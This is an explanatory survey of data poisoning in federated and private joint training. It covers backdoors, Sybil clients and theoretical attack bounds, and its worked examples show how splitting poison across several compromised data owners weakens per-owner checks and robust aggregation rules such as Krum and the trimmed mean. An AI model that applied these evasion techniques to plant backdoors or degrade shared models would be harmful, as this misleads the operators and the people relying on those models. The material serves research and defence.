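# Spreading poisoned data across several contributors in collaborative training

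## Joint training, poisoning and checks on a single contributor

Joint training, or collaborative learning, means training one machine-learning model on data that several parties hold and prefer not to share. Hospitals can train a diagnostic model together without exchanging scans, and a keyboard app can learn from what millions of people type without collecting their messages. The best-known form is federated learning. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) lists Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's Siri and the credit-risk models of the Chinese bank WeBank among the systems that use it.

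Each party that brings its own dataset is a *data owner*. Nobody else inspects that dataset, so a dishonest owner can fill it with examples that teach the model something false, which is called *data poisoning*. An attacker who controls several *compromised owners* can divide the poison among them so that each dataset looks more or less ordinary, instead of putting it all in one dataset, where it may stand out. How much this helps the attacker depends on how the joint training works and on what a defender can inspect.

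### Federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced federated learning together with its standard algorithm, federated averaging. Data owners here go by the name of *clients*, and a central server coordinates them. One round runs as follows:

1. The server picks a random subset $S_t$ of the clients and sends them the current model, a long vector of parameters $w_t$.
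2. Each chosen client $k$ trains that model for a few passes over its own $n_k$ examples and arrives at its own version, $w_{t+1}^k$.
3. The client sends this version back, or equivalently its *update*, the difference $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$. The examples stay on the device.
4. The server averages what it receives, giving each client a weight in proportion to its number of examples:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_k, \qquad n = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k .$$

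Each client reports its own count $n_k$, so it can lie about it. If ten clients hold 100 examples each, each has a tenth of the influence, but a client that falsely claims 900 gets half. In their survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) point out that compromised clients can raise their influence this way.

Federated learning takes two forms. In *cross-device* learning, the clients are phones or similar devices, numbering from a few thousand to billions, and each round uses a small fraction of them. In *cross-silo* learning, the clients are organisations such as banks, numbering up to about a hundred, and all of them normally take part in every round.

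### Private joint training

The other arrangement uses *secure multi-party computation*, a family of cryptographic protocols that let several parties compute a result from their inputs without revealing anything beyond what the result itself gives away. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) describes its usual form in machine learning. The data owners, who may be numerous, first *secret-share* their datasets among a small group of servers. To share the number 17 between two servers, for instance, an owner can draw a random number below 100, such as 62, and send it to one server and 55 to the other. The two shares add up to 17 modulo 100, but each alone is just a random number. The servers then run the whole training procedure on such shares, exchanging messages when the arithmetic requires it, and the finished model also exists only as shares. The same kind of protocol handles users'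 queries and reveals only the prediction.

Some of these protocols detect when a participant departs from the prescribed computation, but they do not protect against false inputs. If an owner secret-shares a thousand mislabelled images, the servers will train on them.

### What poisoning is for

Rose and colleagues distinguish three aims of poisoning. A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input carries a chosen pattern, the *trigger*. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a long survey of the field, gives an example in which the attacker adds a small visual artefact to training images of green cars and labels them as birds. The trained model classifies ordinary cars correctly but labels a green car with the artefact as a bird. *Targeted* poisoning needs no trigger, because the attacker picks certain inputs beforehand, such as ten particular photographs,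 and tries to make the model misclassify those. *Indiscriminate* poisoning lowers the model's overall accuracy. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that a competitor could sensibly attempt this, since an operator whose handwriting model reaches 80% accuracy may never find out that it could have reached 85%.

These names vary between sources. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* uses "targeted" and "backdoor" for a single class, while the 2023 taxonomy of NIST, the US standards institute, gives them separate headings and calls the indiscriminate kind "availability poisoning". Attacks are also classed by method, as data poisoning or *model poisoning*. In data poisoning, the attacker changes a client's examples and lets the client train on them normally, while in model poisoning the attacker takes over the client's software and writes the update directly. Model poisoning is at least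 as strong, because the attacker can send any update that a poisoned dataset would produce. It exists only in federated learning, since an owner in private joint training hands over data and computes nothing.

The usual measure of a backdoor is the *attack success rate*, the share of inputs carrying the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class, excluding inputs that already belong to that class. The definition adapts easily to attacks without a trigger. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, trained a classifier of handwritten digits with ten honest clients, each holding a single digit, and then added malicious clients whose images of 1s were labelled 7. They measured success as the share of 1s that the final model classified as 7s. One malicious client achieved 35.9% and two achieved 96.2%, while accuracy on the other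 nine digits fell only from 90.2% to 88.8%. The success rate jumped because a single honest client held all the correctly labelled 1s, so two attackers outnumbered it. If many honest clients held 1s, the attacker would need correspondingly more malicious clients.

### What a check on one owner has to work with

The obvious defence is a *per-owner check*, which scores each owner's data or update separately and rejects it if the score passes a threshold. It might, for example, reject any update much larger than usual. The check's *true-positive rate* is the share of compromised owners it flags, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of honest owners it flags. Changing the threshold to catch more compromised owners usually flags more honest ones too. If 10 of 1,000 owners are compromised, a false-positive rate of 1% would flag about ten honest owners, as many as are compromised. Rose and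 colleagues ask for a high true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate because accusing an innocent hospital can have legal consequences.

The score can only use what the owner hands over, and this varies a good deal.

| Arrangement | What the owner hands over | What a per-owner check can use |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pooled training | The dataset | Raw examples and labels |
| Federated learning | An update in each round | That update |
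| Federated learning with secure aggregation | A masked update | Nothing; only the sum over all clients is readable |
| Private joint training | Secret shares of the dataset | Nothing readable; any test has to run inside the protocol |

With raw data, a defender can look for mislabelled or odd examples, and most older defences do this. Poisoning is much harder to detect from an update, for three reasons given by Fung and colleagues. Honest clients hold lopsided data, so their updates legitimately point in different directions. Each update also depends on a random draw of examples, and the server may have no clean test data to try an update on. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* cites an experiment in which attackers with 10% of the devices planted a backdoor despite anomaly detectors at the server, using poisoned updates that looked much like honest ones.

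Even the update is often unavailable, for a good reason. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, consider a keyboard model with at least one parameter for each word in the vocabulary. Such a parameter changes only if the user typed that word, so anyone who reads the update can read off the user's recent vocabulary. But the averaging formula needs only sums. *Secure aggregation*, a special case of secure multi-party computation, gives the server the sum and hides the terms. In the basic version each pair of users $u$ and $v$ agrees on a random mask, which one of them adds and the other subtracts. User $u$, whose update is $x_u$, sends

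$$y_u = x_u + \sum_{v} p_{u,v} \pmod R, \qquad p_{u,v} = -p_{v,u},$$

and when the server adds up all the $y_u$ every mask meets its opposite, leaving $\sum_u x_u$. Suppose three users hold 5, 7 and 9, with $R = 100$ and masks of 30 (users 1 and 2), 45 (users 1 and 3) and 60 (users 2 and 3). They send 80, 37 and 4. These add up to 121, which is 21 modulo 100, the correct total, and none of the three messages gives away its sender's number. The full protocol also copes with phones that drop out halfway and leave masks without a partner. Users deposit secret shares of their masks with each other beforehand, so that the survivors can help the server remove the leftovers, and up to a third of the users may fail in this way.

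A masked poisoned update looks as random as a masked honest one, so the server cannot score each owner's update. *SAFELearning* (2021) concludes that an attacker can submit any parameters. Fung and colleagues assume that secure aggregation is switched off. The conflict between hiding updates and checking them was there from the beginning. McMahan and colleagues saw it as an advantage that the server can average updates without knowing where they came from, and suggested that clients could send them through an anonymising network such as Tor.

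### How one attacker comes to hold several owners

Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, a systematisation of research on distributed backdoors, list three ways to carry out such an attack: hacked devices, false identities, and colluding organisations. The false identities, called *Sybils*, suit any system that lets new clients join freely.

Shejwalkar and colleagues, half of them at Google, are the main sceptics about how realistic such attacks are. Attack papers often assume that a quarter of the clients are compromised. For Gboard, with about a billion installations, that would be 250 million phones. An attacker would have to buy devices at roughly $25 each and break into them, rent an existing botnet, or subvert a popular app, and then stay hidden from anti-abuse systems. The researchers consider 0.1% of clients a practical ceiling for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which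 requires breaking into the device. In their tests on handwritten characters, data poisoning at the 0.1% level lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 81.4% under plain averaging. Model poisoning at 0.01% lowered it to 73.4%, but simple defences such as limiting the size of each update removed most of the harm.

The cost argument is persuasive for phones. It applies only partly to backdoors, because these experiments covered indiscriminate poisoning, and a backdoor has a narrower goal and may need fewer attackers. The disagreement about Sybils comes from different assumptions. Fung and colleagues assume that the attacker gets past account verification, whereas Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the provider has dealt with the problem before deploying anything.

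There is less evidence about organisations. Shejwalkar and colleagues found data poisoning completely ineffective in their cross-silo tests, and thought model poisoning unlikely among banks and hospitals that are bound by contract and use professionally maintained software. *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2022) also considers organisations harder to compromise than devices. But *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* points out that one bad client would be insignificant among millions of phones but could have an enormous effect among a few dozen organisations, where it can also attack in every round. Contracts make compromise less likely but do little to limit the damage if it happens, and they may also do little to stop an owner who is party to the scheme.

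### The budget, and two things to divide

Saying that an attacker "controls four clients" leaves out most of what matters. Lian and colleagues write the poisoning budget as $\mathcal{B} = (|\mathcal{M}|, U, P, \Omega, Q)$, where

- $|\mathcal{M}|$ is the number of compromised clients,
- $U$ is the number of malicious updates that they submit to aggregation,
- $P$ is the number of poisoned samples behind those updates,
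- $\Omega$ is the total weight of those updates in the averages, and
- $Q$ is the number of trigger pixels that the poisoned samples carry.

The first two can differ widely. If 4 of 100 clients are compromised and the server draws 10 at random each round, an average round contains 0.4 malicious updates, and about 65% of rounds contain none. Private joint training has no client updates to count, so the budget is the number of owners the attacker controls and the number of poisoned samples they contribute. The number of samples can be small, since Rose and colleagues note that stealthy attacks need less than 1% of the training set.

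An attacker who controls several data owners can distribute the poison in two ways. The first is to divide the poisoned samples among the owners. If 500 poisoned samples sit in one owner's dataset of 5,000, they make up 10% of it. Spread evenly over ten such datasets, they make up 1% of each, so a check on each owner's data has much less evidence to work with. Every poisoned sample still carries the complete trigger, if there is one. In private joint training, the servers train on the union of all the datasets, which is the same in both cases. Federated learning behaves similarly when every client takes part and computes a single gradient step (the small correction that lowers the model's error) on all its data. The weighted average of the clients' steps then equals the step on the pooled data, an identity that McMahan and colleagues start from. Swapping poisoned samples in one client for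 clean ones in others therefore leaves the average unchanged, while the individual updates move closer to normal. With several local passes per round, the equality is only approximate.

The other sense is to divide the *trigger pattern*, as a much-copied attack of 2020 did. Each compromised client poisons its samples with one fragment, and the complete pattern appears only later, when the attacker uses the backdoor. This changes the training data themselves. If 2,000 poisoned samples each carry a 16-pixel trigger, they contain 32,000 trigger pixels. If the trigger is split into four equal pieces, with one piece per sample, the same 2,000 samples contain 8,000. The attacker can restore the total by poisoning four times as many samples, but that changes $P$. To compare a split trigger fairly with a whole one, researchers therefore have to choose which part of the budget to hold fixed.

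Papers use "distributed" for both, and for some attacks that divide neither. Lian and colleagues found several such attacks, in which all the compromised clients share one complete trigger and coordinate only the updates they send.

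## The first theory of several corrupted contributors, 2017 to 2019

### What division does to a check

An example shows how much weaker a per-owner check becomes when an attacker divides the poison among several owners. Suppose twenty hospitals train a shared model and each contributes 5,000 labelled scans. An automatic test marks labels that look wrong, and the defender counts the marks in each hospital's data. Because of ordinary mistakes, the test marks 2% of honest labels, so an honest hospital has about 100 marks, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{5000 \times 0.02 \times 0.98} \approx 9.9$. The alarm sounds at three standard deviations above the average, or about 130 marks. About one honest hospital in 500 would reach that number by chance.

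The attacker replaces 250 honest scans with poisoned ones, and the test marks all 250. It would have marked about five of the honest scans they replaced, so the attack adds about 245 marked scans.

| What the defender counts | Excess marks | Standard deviation | Excess in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital with all 250 poisoned scans | 245 | 9.9 | 24.7 |
| One of ten hospitals with 25 each | 24.5 | 9.9 | 2.5 |
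| Those ten hospitals together | 245 | 31.3 | 7.8 |
| All twenty hospitals together | 245 | 44.3 | 5.5 |

In general, let $B$ poisoned samples be spread evenly over $k$ owners with $n$ samples each, and let $r$ be the honest rate of marks. The excess in one compromised owner, in standard deviations, is

$$z_{\text{owner}} = \frac{(1-r)\,B/k}{\sqrt{n\,r(1-r)}} = \frac{z_1}{k},$$

where $z_1$ is the value when one owner holds everything. Counting the $k$ compromised owners together restores the full excess but multiplies the variance by $k$, so the pooled signal is $z_1/\sqrt{k}$. With ten owners, the individual signal is a tenth of what it was and the pooled signal a little under a third.

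An excess of 2.5 is below the alarm threshold only on average. Chance would push about three in ten of the compromised hospitals over it, unless the attacker knew the threshold and kept every count below it. The defender could also lower the threshold to about 1.2 standard deviations, halfway between the honest and compromised averages. This would catch about 89% of the compromised hospitals but wrongly flag about 11% of the honest ones.

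Pooling avoids that trade-off, but the defender must know the normal rate of marks more precisely. The poison raises the overall rate from 2% to 2.245%, so a defender who is unsure whether 2% or 2.25% is normal learns nothing from the pooled count. If a single hospital held all the poison, its rate would be 6.9%, which is hard to mistake for normal. Pooling also requires the hospitals to have similar honest rates. If those rates vary with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, the excess across all twenty hospitals falls from 5.5 standard deviations to about 2.0.

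Even when the pooled count detects poison, it doesn't identify the hospitals that supplied it. The defender also doesn't know which ten hospitals to pool. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten hospitals out of twenty, and some of those groups will have high counts by chance. A simple correction for that many tests raises the alarm threshold from 3 to about 5.7 standard deviations, which the group of ten compromised hospitals still exceeds at 7.8. If the ten were among a hundred hospitals, the corrected threshold would be about 8.2, and the same poison would go undetected.

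### A guarantee for the attacker

A weakened check matters only if the divided poison still works. *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks* (2019), by Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed, presents a theorem on what an attacker can achieve against any learning procedure, including one with built-in defences.

In this model, $m$ parties take turns sending training examples, and the attacker chooses $k$ of the parties to compromise at the start. When a compromised party sends an example, the attacker draws it from any distribution within a *total variation distance* of $p$ from the honest one. That distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. At $p = 1$ the attacker can use any distribution, while at $p = 0.005$ it controls roughly one in 200 of the compromised parties' examples.

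Now take any bad property of the finished model, such as misclassifying one particular scan, and let $\mu$ be its probability without an attack. Mahloujifar and colleagues prove that some attack raises this probability to at least

$$\mu^{\,1 - pk/m},$$

less an arbitrarily small amount if the attack has to run in polynomial time. With complete control of half the parties, a failure that had a chance of 1% gets a chance of 10%.

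The bound depends on $p$ and $k$ only through $pk/m$, which is the poisoned share of the whole training set if all parties contribute equally. Complete control of one hospital in twenty gives $pk/m = 0.05$, and so does control of a tenth of the data in ten of them. In both cases the guaranteed chance of failure rises from 1% to 1.26%, so dividing the poison does not lower the guarantee. However, the theorem gives only a minimum, so the best attack of one kind may still beat the best of the other.

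The theorem also covers parties that send many examples in one message, with $p$ limiting how far the whole message may depart from an honest one. If each hospital sends its dataset in a single message, then by the definition of total variation distance, any check on one owner's data can have a true-positive rate at most $p$ above its false-positive rate. For ten hospitals at $p = 0.1$, that is ten percentage points. Limiting each example separately protects the attacker much less, because 5,000 slightly altered examples can add up to a visibly odd dataset. The divided poison in the table corresponds to $p = 0.005$ per scan and already produces an excess of 2.5 standard deviations.

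### How the proof works

The method comes from cryptographic research on *coin-tossing protocols*, in which several parties generate a random bit together and some of them try to bias it. On its turn, the attacker simulates the rest of the training with random honest data. If the simulated model has the bad property, the attacker submits the first example from that simulation. Otherwise, it simulates again. Everything it submits could have come from an honest party. If honest labels are always correct, the poisoned labels are too, so counting suspect labels does not reveal the attack.

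The probability then follows in three steps.

1. Imagine that the attacker controls every example. The procedure then produces exactly those honest runs that end badly, and makes each of them $1/\mu$ times as likely as before. This factor is a product, with one term for each example in the run.
2. In reality, let the attacker hold $k$ parties picked at random and tamper with each of their examples with probability $p$. Any given example comes under its control with probability $q = pk/m$. A bad run now gains only the terms of the controlled examples. The geometric mean of this gain, over all the ways the control could fall, is $(1/\mu)^q$.
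3. An arithmetic mean is never smaller than the geometric mean, so on average a bad run becomes at least $(1/\mu)^q$ times as likely. The bad runs had a total probability of $\mu$, which becomes at least $\mu \cdot \mu^{-q} = \mu^{1-q}$. Some group of $k$ parties does at least as well as the average, and the attacker picks that group.

Suppose two parties each toss a fair coin and two heads is the bad result, so that $\mu = 1/4$. An attacker who controls one coin always shows heads and succeeds half the time, which is exactly $(1/4)^{1/2}$. Earlier proofs of this type required each example to fall under the attacker's control independently of the others. That condition isn't met here, because an attacker who controls a hospital controls all its examples. The averaging argument needs only the probability that each example, taken alone, falls under the attacker's control.

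The coin game also refutes a stronger claim in the paper's first version, *Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering* (2018), that the chance of an error on a chosen input rises to at least $\mu + q(1-\mu)$, again less a small amount. For the two coins this would be 5/8, but an attacker who controls one coin can't raise the chance above 1/2. The game does not contradict the 2019 formula.

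### What the guarantee assumes

The attack in the theorem amplifies an existing weakness, so if the bad property never occurs in honest training, $\mu$ is zero and remains zero. The gain is also small when the poisoned share is small. In the hospital example, $pk/m$ is 0.25%, and a failure chance of 1% rises only to 1.01%. Mahloujifar and colleagues acknowledge that attacks designed against one specific learner achieve more, and present the gain from their own attack as a minimum that no defence can remove.

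The guarantee is weaker still for the model's average error, which increases by at least $\frac{pk}{2m}\nu$, where $\nu$ is the variance of the error between honest training runs. If that error has a standard deviation of two percentage points, an attacker who completely controls half the parties is guaranteed to increase it by only 0.01 percentage points. The theorem is therefore much more informative about a single scan that the model might well get wrong without an attack than about average error.

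It also gives the attacker a lot of knowledge, because the attacker must be able to draw samples from every honest party's distribution to simulate the rest of the training. The paper defends this by analogy with encryption, where a standard definition of security lets the attacker have messages of its choice encrypted, even if this is unlikely in practice. The paper adds that the attacker does not need to see the honest parties' actual data. In federated learning, the state of the shared model after each round is enough, so the argument still holds under secure aggregation.

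The 2018 proof allows the attacker $16\ln(2M/\varepsilon)/(\varepsilon^2\mu^2)$ simulated training runs for each submitted example, where $M$ is the number of examples and $\varepsilon$ is the shortfall that the attacker accepts. With 100,000 examples, $\mu = 1\%$ and a shortfall of one percentage point, this comes to about 27 billion runs per example. The number is polynomial, and a cruder version of the attack would probably need far fewer runs, but the theorem does not describe a practical attack. It also shows only that the attack works for *some* group of $k$ parties, so an attacker who has broken into three particular hospitals has no guarantee of success.

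### When most owners are honest

The theory of defense is slightly older. *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Qiao and Valiant, 2017) uses the example of a phone keyboard that has to learn which words people mean by a given misspelling. No single phone has enough data, and a few phones may belong to people who want to embarrass the company. The task is to estimate the probability of each word from batches of $n$ samples, one batch per phone. An attacker controls a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the batches and can choose their contents after seeing all the honest ones.

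Suppose the samples are pooled, with no record of who sent which. Jain and Orlitsky (2019), in *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches*, use a two-word example to show that this limits how accurately the defender can estimate the word probabilities. In the first case, genuine samples always contain the first word, while in the second case, a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them contain the second word. An attacker who supplies a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the samples can make the first case look exactly like the second. Any estimate must therefore have an error of at least $\varepsilon$ in one of the two cases, measured as the sum of the absolute errors in the probabilities, and more data does not help.

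With the batches kept apart, the attainable error falls to

$$O\!\left(\eta + \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{n}}\right),$$

where $\eta$ is the most by which an honest phone's own distribution may differ from the target. If 10% of the phones are corrupt and each sends 100 samples, the limit drops from about 10% to about 1%, leaving constant factors aside and assuming that honest phones are alike.

The hospital arithmetic explains where the square root comes from. A compromised hospital can hide about three standard deviations of marks, or 30 scans in 5,000, before the alarm sounds. That is 0.6% of its data. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of hospitals do this, they shift the overall rate by

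$$\varepsilon \cdot 3\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}},$$

which is the same $\varepsilon/\sqrt{n}$. Four corrupt hospitals out of twenty could hide about 120 scans among 100,000. With datasets four times as large they could hide about 240, but these would be only half as large a share. Jain and Orlitsky build their method on this observation. For a given set of words, they compare each batch's frequency with the median over all batches, ignore small deviations, and delete batches at random with a preference for those that deviate most. Corrupt batches that remain are too close to the median to move the average much.

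No method can improve on the rate. Suppose $n = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 10\%$, and the defender must decide whether a coin lands heads 49.65% or 50.35% of the time. Batches of 100 tosses from the two coins are so similar that an attacker who controls a tenth of the batches can make up the whole difference between them. The complete collection then has the same distribution for either coin, so the defender cannot identify the real coin even with infinitely many batches. Qiao and Valiant prove this by constructing the corrupt batches explicitly.

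Their own algorithm mainly showed that the task was possible. It estimates the probability of every possible set of words, so its running time is exponential in the vocabulary, and it tolerates at most one corrupt batch in 900. A second algorithm avoids the exponential dependence on vocabulary, but its running time grows very quickly with the batch size. Chen, Li and Moitra (2019), in *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, and Jain and Orlitsky independently found much faster methods. Jain and Orlitsky's method runs in polynomial time and is proven to work with up to 40% of batches corrupt, but the constant in its error bound is very loose. With 10% of batches corrupt, the bound improves on the $\varepsilon$ error for samples not grouped by batch only above about 23,000 samples per batch. In simulations, the method did far better than its bound and came close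 to an estimator given a list of the corrupt batches.

All of this requires an honest majority. If half the batches are corrupt, they can look like honest samples from a different distribution, and the defender can't tell which half to trust. The first example, with ten corrupt hospitals out of twenty, is exactly at that limit. The defender could detect them from the pooled count because the 2% rate was already known, but methods for untrusted batches have to infer such a rate from the owners' data.

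### From word frequencies to trained models

*On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) moved from estimating frequencies to training classifiers. Its results cover a broad class of models and assume that all honest sources draw from the same distribution. The procedure keeps a source if its dataset is close to those of at least half of the other sources, then trains normally on the sources it kept. Two datasets count as close if every model in the class has nearly the same error on both. A corrupt source that is kept must resemble at least one honest source, so it can do only limited harm.

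With $k$ of $m$ sources corrupt and $\varepsilon = k/m$ below one half, the error above that of the best possible model is of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(m-k)\,n}} + \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{n}},$$

up to constants and logarithms. The first part is what the honest data alone would allow, and the second is the price of the attack. For four corrupt hospitals in twenty, the sum is about 0.6%, against 1.4% for an honest hospital that trains alone on its 5,000 scans. These are rates without their constants, so only the comparison means anything, and it favours joining in despite the attackers. Results on robust aggregation rules from the same years contain the same two terms.

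Konstantinov and colleagues also prove that merging all the data first loses this advantage. For any learner that does so, there is a data distribution and an attack that leave its error above $\varepsilon/(8(1-\varepsilon))$ with probability greater than 1/20, no matter how much data there is. Private joint training normally merges the datasets, so to keep the advantage, the protocol would have to track ownership and run the comparison between sources on secret shares.

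Adding more owners does not solve the problem either, because another of their lower bounds, of order $\varepsilon/n$, does not depend on the number of owners. If a fixed fraction of owners is corrupt, only larger datasets per owner can push the error towards its minimum.

### Why the two theories do not conflict

According to Mahloujifar and colleagues, an attacker who controls some of the parties can harm any learner. The results on untrusted sources, however, describe learners on which such an attacker has little effect. Konstantinov and colleagues attribute the difference to assumptions about the parties, since the attack theorem lets each party have its own distribution, which makes learning much harder. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the theorem also holds when all the distributions are the same.

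The better one, given in the 2019 attack paper itself, is that the attack needs an initial chance of failure to amplify. Suppose the bad property is that the estimate is off by more than the robust method allows. With enough data, the chance of this may be one in a million, and an attacker who controls a tenth of the training set is guaranteed to raise it to about four in a million. Both theorems hold, and the defender has little to worry about. Now suppose the bad property is that the model misclassifies a particular borderline scan, which honest training gets wrong 20% of the time. The same attacker is guaranteed to raise that to about 23.5%, and a bound on the average error does not prevent this, because one scan barely affects the average.

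The same gap allows backdoors. The robust learning results limit the error on ordinary inputs, which almost never carry the attacker's trigger. A model can therefore satisfy the bound of Konstantinov and colleagues and still misclassify every input that carries the trigger. The 120 scans that four hospitals could hide make up 0.12% of the training data, and according to Rose and colleagues, stealthy attacks need less than 1%.

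## Robust averaging and similarity checks, 2017 to 2020

The methods for untrusted batches compare datasets, but a federated server receives only updates. Plain averaging is a poor way to combine them when some clients are malicious. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single client can dictate the result of any fixed weighted sum. If the server computes $\sum_i \lambda_i V_i$ from the updates $V_1, \dots, V_n$ and the attacker wants the result to be $U$, client $n$ sends

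$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i<n} \lambda_i V_i\Big).$$

Suppose nine honest clients each send 3 for some parameter, and an attacker who controls a tenth client wants the average to be −5. The tenth client then sends −77. The attacker must know the other updates to calculate this value, and Blanchard and colleagues assume that it does. They follow research on *Byzantine* failures in distributed computing, where a faulty machine may send anything and collude with other faulty machines.

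A value of −77 among 3s is easy to spot. The early defences replace the average with an *aggregation rule* that limits how much a minority of such outliers can change the result.

### Krum

If the server uses the one update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others, it can stop a lone attacker but not two. Suppose eight honest clients send values near 3, and one malicious client sends 1,000. A second malicious client sends 114, which is the average of all ten values. The average always has the smallest sum of squared distances, so the server selects 114.

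Blanchard and colleagues fixed this by ignoring distant updates when scoring each candidate. They named their rule *Krum*, after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine empire. With $n$ clients, of which at most $f$ are malicious, the server gives each update the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert V_i - V_j \rVert^2,$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n - f - 2$ other updates nearest to $V_i$. It then uses the single update with the lowest score. In the example, with $f = 2$, the score of 114 comes from its distances to six honest updates and is enormous, while an honest update scores almost zero.

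The proof requires $2f + 2 < n$, so the rule tolerates up to eight malicious clients in twenty. It also assumes that all honest updates are independent draws from one distribution with little scatter. If $g$ is the true gradient and $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ is the typical distance of an honest update from it, in a model with $d$ parameters, the condition is

$$\eta(n,f)\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma < \lVert g \rVert .$$

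The paper's formula for $\eta$ gives about 9.5 for four malicious clients in twenty, so the guarantee requires the typical error in an honest client's update to be less than roughly a tenth of the gradient's size. Clients can reduce this error by using more examples per update. But the gradient shrinks as the model approaches its best parameters, so the guarantee no longer holds late in training.

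Krum also discards the work of every client except one. *Multi-Krum* keeps several updates with low scores and averages them.

### Medians and trimmed means

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, treated each parameter separately. One of their rules takes the median of the values that the $m$ clients send for it. The other is the *trimmed mean*,

$$g_k = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)\,m} \sum_{x \in U_k} x,$$

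where $U_k$ contains the values for parameter $k$ that remain after the server removes the largest and the smallest fraction $\beta$. The trimmed fraction must be at least the malicious fraction $\alpha$ and below one half. The server therefore needs an upper limit on the number of attackers, which the median does not require.

For well-behaved losses and honest clients with identically distributed data, the trimmed mean has error of order $\alpha/\sqrt{n} + 1/\sqrt{nm}$, where $n$ is now the number of examples per client. No method can improve on this rate. The first term is the error added by the attack, and it matches the term Konstantinov and colleagues found for untrusted datasets. The median has an extra term of order $1/n$, which matters when clients hold little data.

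Yin and colleagues tested both rules on handwritten digits divided at random among the clients. Compromised clients replaced every label $y$ with $9 - y$ and then trained normally, so they sent updates of moderate size.

| Test accuracy | 2 of 40 clients compromised, logistic regression | 1 of 10 clients compromised, convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Average, no attack | 88.0% | 94.3% |
| Average | 76.8% | 77.3% |
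| Median | 87.2% | 87.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 86.9% | 90.7% |

The rules recovered nearly all the lost accuracy in the simple model but rather less in the network. The trimmed mean had an advantage because the researchers set $\beta$ to the true fraction of malicious contributors, which a real server would not know.

The *geometric median* treats each update as a whole. It is the point with the smallest total distance to all updates $w_k$, whose weights are $\alpha_k$:

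$$\hat z = \arg\min_z \sum_k \alpha_k \lVert z - w_k \rVert .$$

If the distances were squared, this formula would give the ordinary average. Because they aren't, an update has the same strength of influence at any distance, so an attacker gains nothing by moving a malicious update further away. The result stays bounded as long as malicious clients hold less than half the total weight.

Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, applied this rule to batches of clients. The server averages the gradients within each batch, which reduces the noise in honest clients' gradients, and takes the geometric median of the batch averages. One malicious client can spoil a whole batch, so the number of batches must be more than twice the number of malicious clients. Attackers do the most damage when they land in separate batches. With ten batches of two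 clients, four malicious clients spoil four batches when separated and only two when paired.

Krum, the trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median require individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. In *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019) found a way to compute the geometric median from averages alone. The server sends out a guess $z$, and each client divides its weight by the distance between $z$ and its own model. Secure averaging with these weights gives the next guess. Three repetitions were enough in practice, which tripled communication. Each client reports its own distance, so the method works only if compromised clients follow this part of the protocol. Pillutla and colleagues state that no rule built from secure averages can withstand clients that lie at this step too.

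Experiments compared the geometric median with plain averaging on handwritten characters from 1,000 writers and the lines of 628 Shakespeare roles. When corrupted clients sent updates designed to reverse the average, plain averaging usually diverged while the geometric median converged. When the clients instead trained on image negatives or reversed text, the geometric median helped a linear model but did about as well as plain averaging on neural networks.

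### One outlier and three moderate updates

All these rules handle a single extreme value well but do much worse against several moderate values that are close together. For example, suppose ten clients each send one number, and the honest clients' numbers average 3 in both cases.

- In the first case, nine honest clients send 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 6, and one malicious client sends 1,000.
- In the second, seven honest clients send 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and three malicious clients all send 5.

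The server is set to tolerate three malicious clients, so Krum uses the five nearest neighbours and the trimmed mean drops the three highest and three lowest values. For single numbers, the geometric median is the same as the ordinary median.

| Rule | One client sends 1,000 | Three clients send 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 102.7 | 3.6 |
| Median | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| Krum | 3 | 5 |

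In the second case, each malicious value equals one that an honest client also sent, so a per-owner check on size could not flag it without also flagging that client. The robust rules also give results further from 3 than the plain average does. The trimmed mean removes the three lowest values, all of them honest, and leaves two of the four 5s. Krum selects 5 because four clients sent that value, so they are each other's nearest neighbours.

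The median also moves more than the average when honest values follow a bell curve instead of being evenly spaced. If three clients in ten all report values one standard deviation above the curve's centre, the average moves by 0.30 standard deviations and the median by 0.57. Robust rules protect against large deviations but can be more sensitive than the average to small ones.

The deviations can be small because the attack is divided among several clients. A single malicious client alongside the nine honest ones in the first case would have to send 9, which is outside the honest range, to move the plain average to 3.6. The median would still be 3.5.

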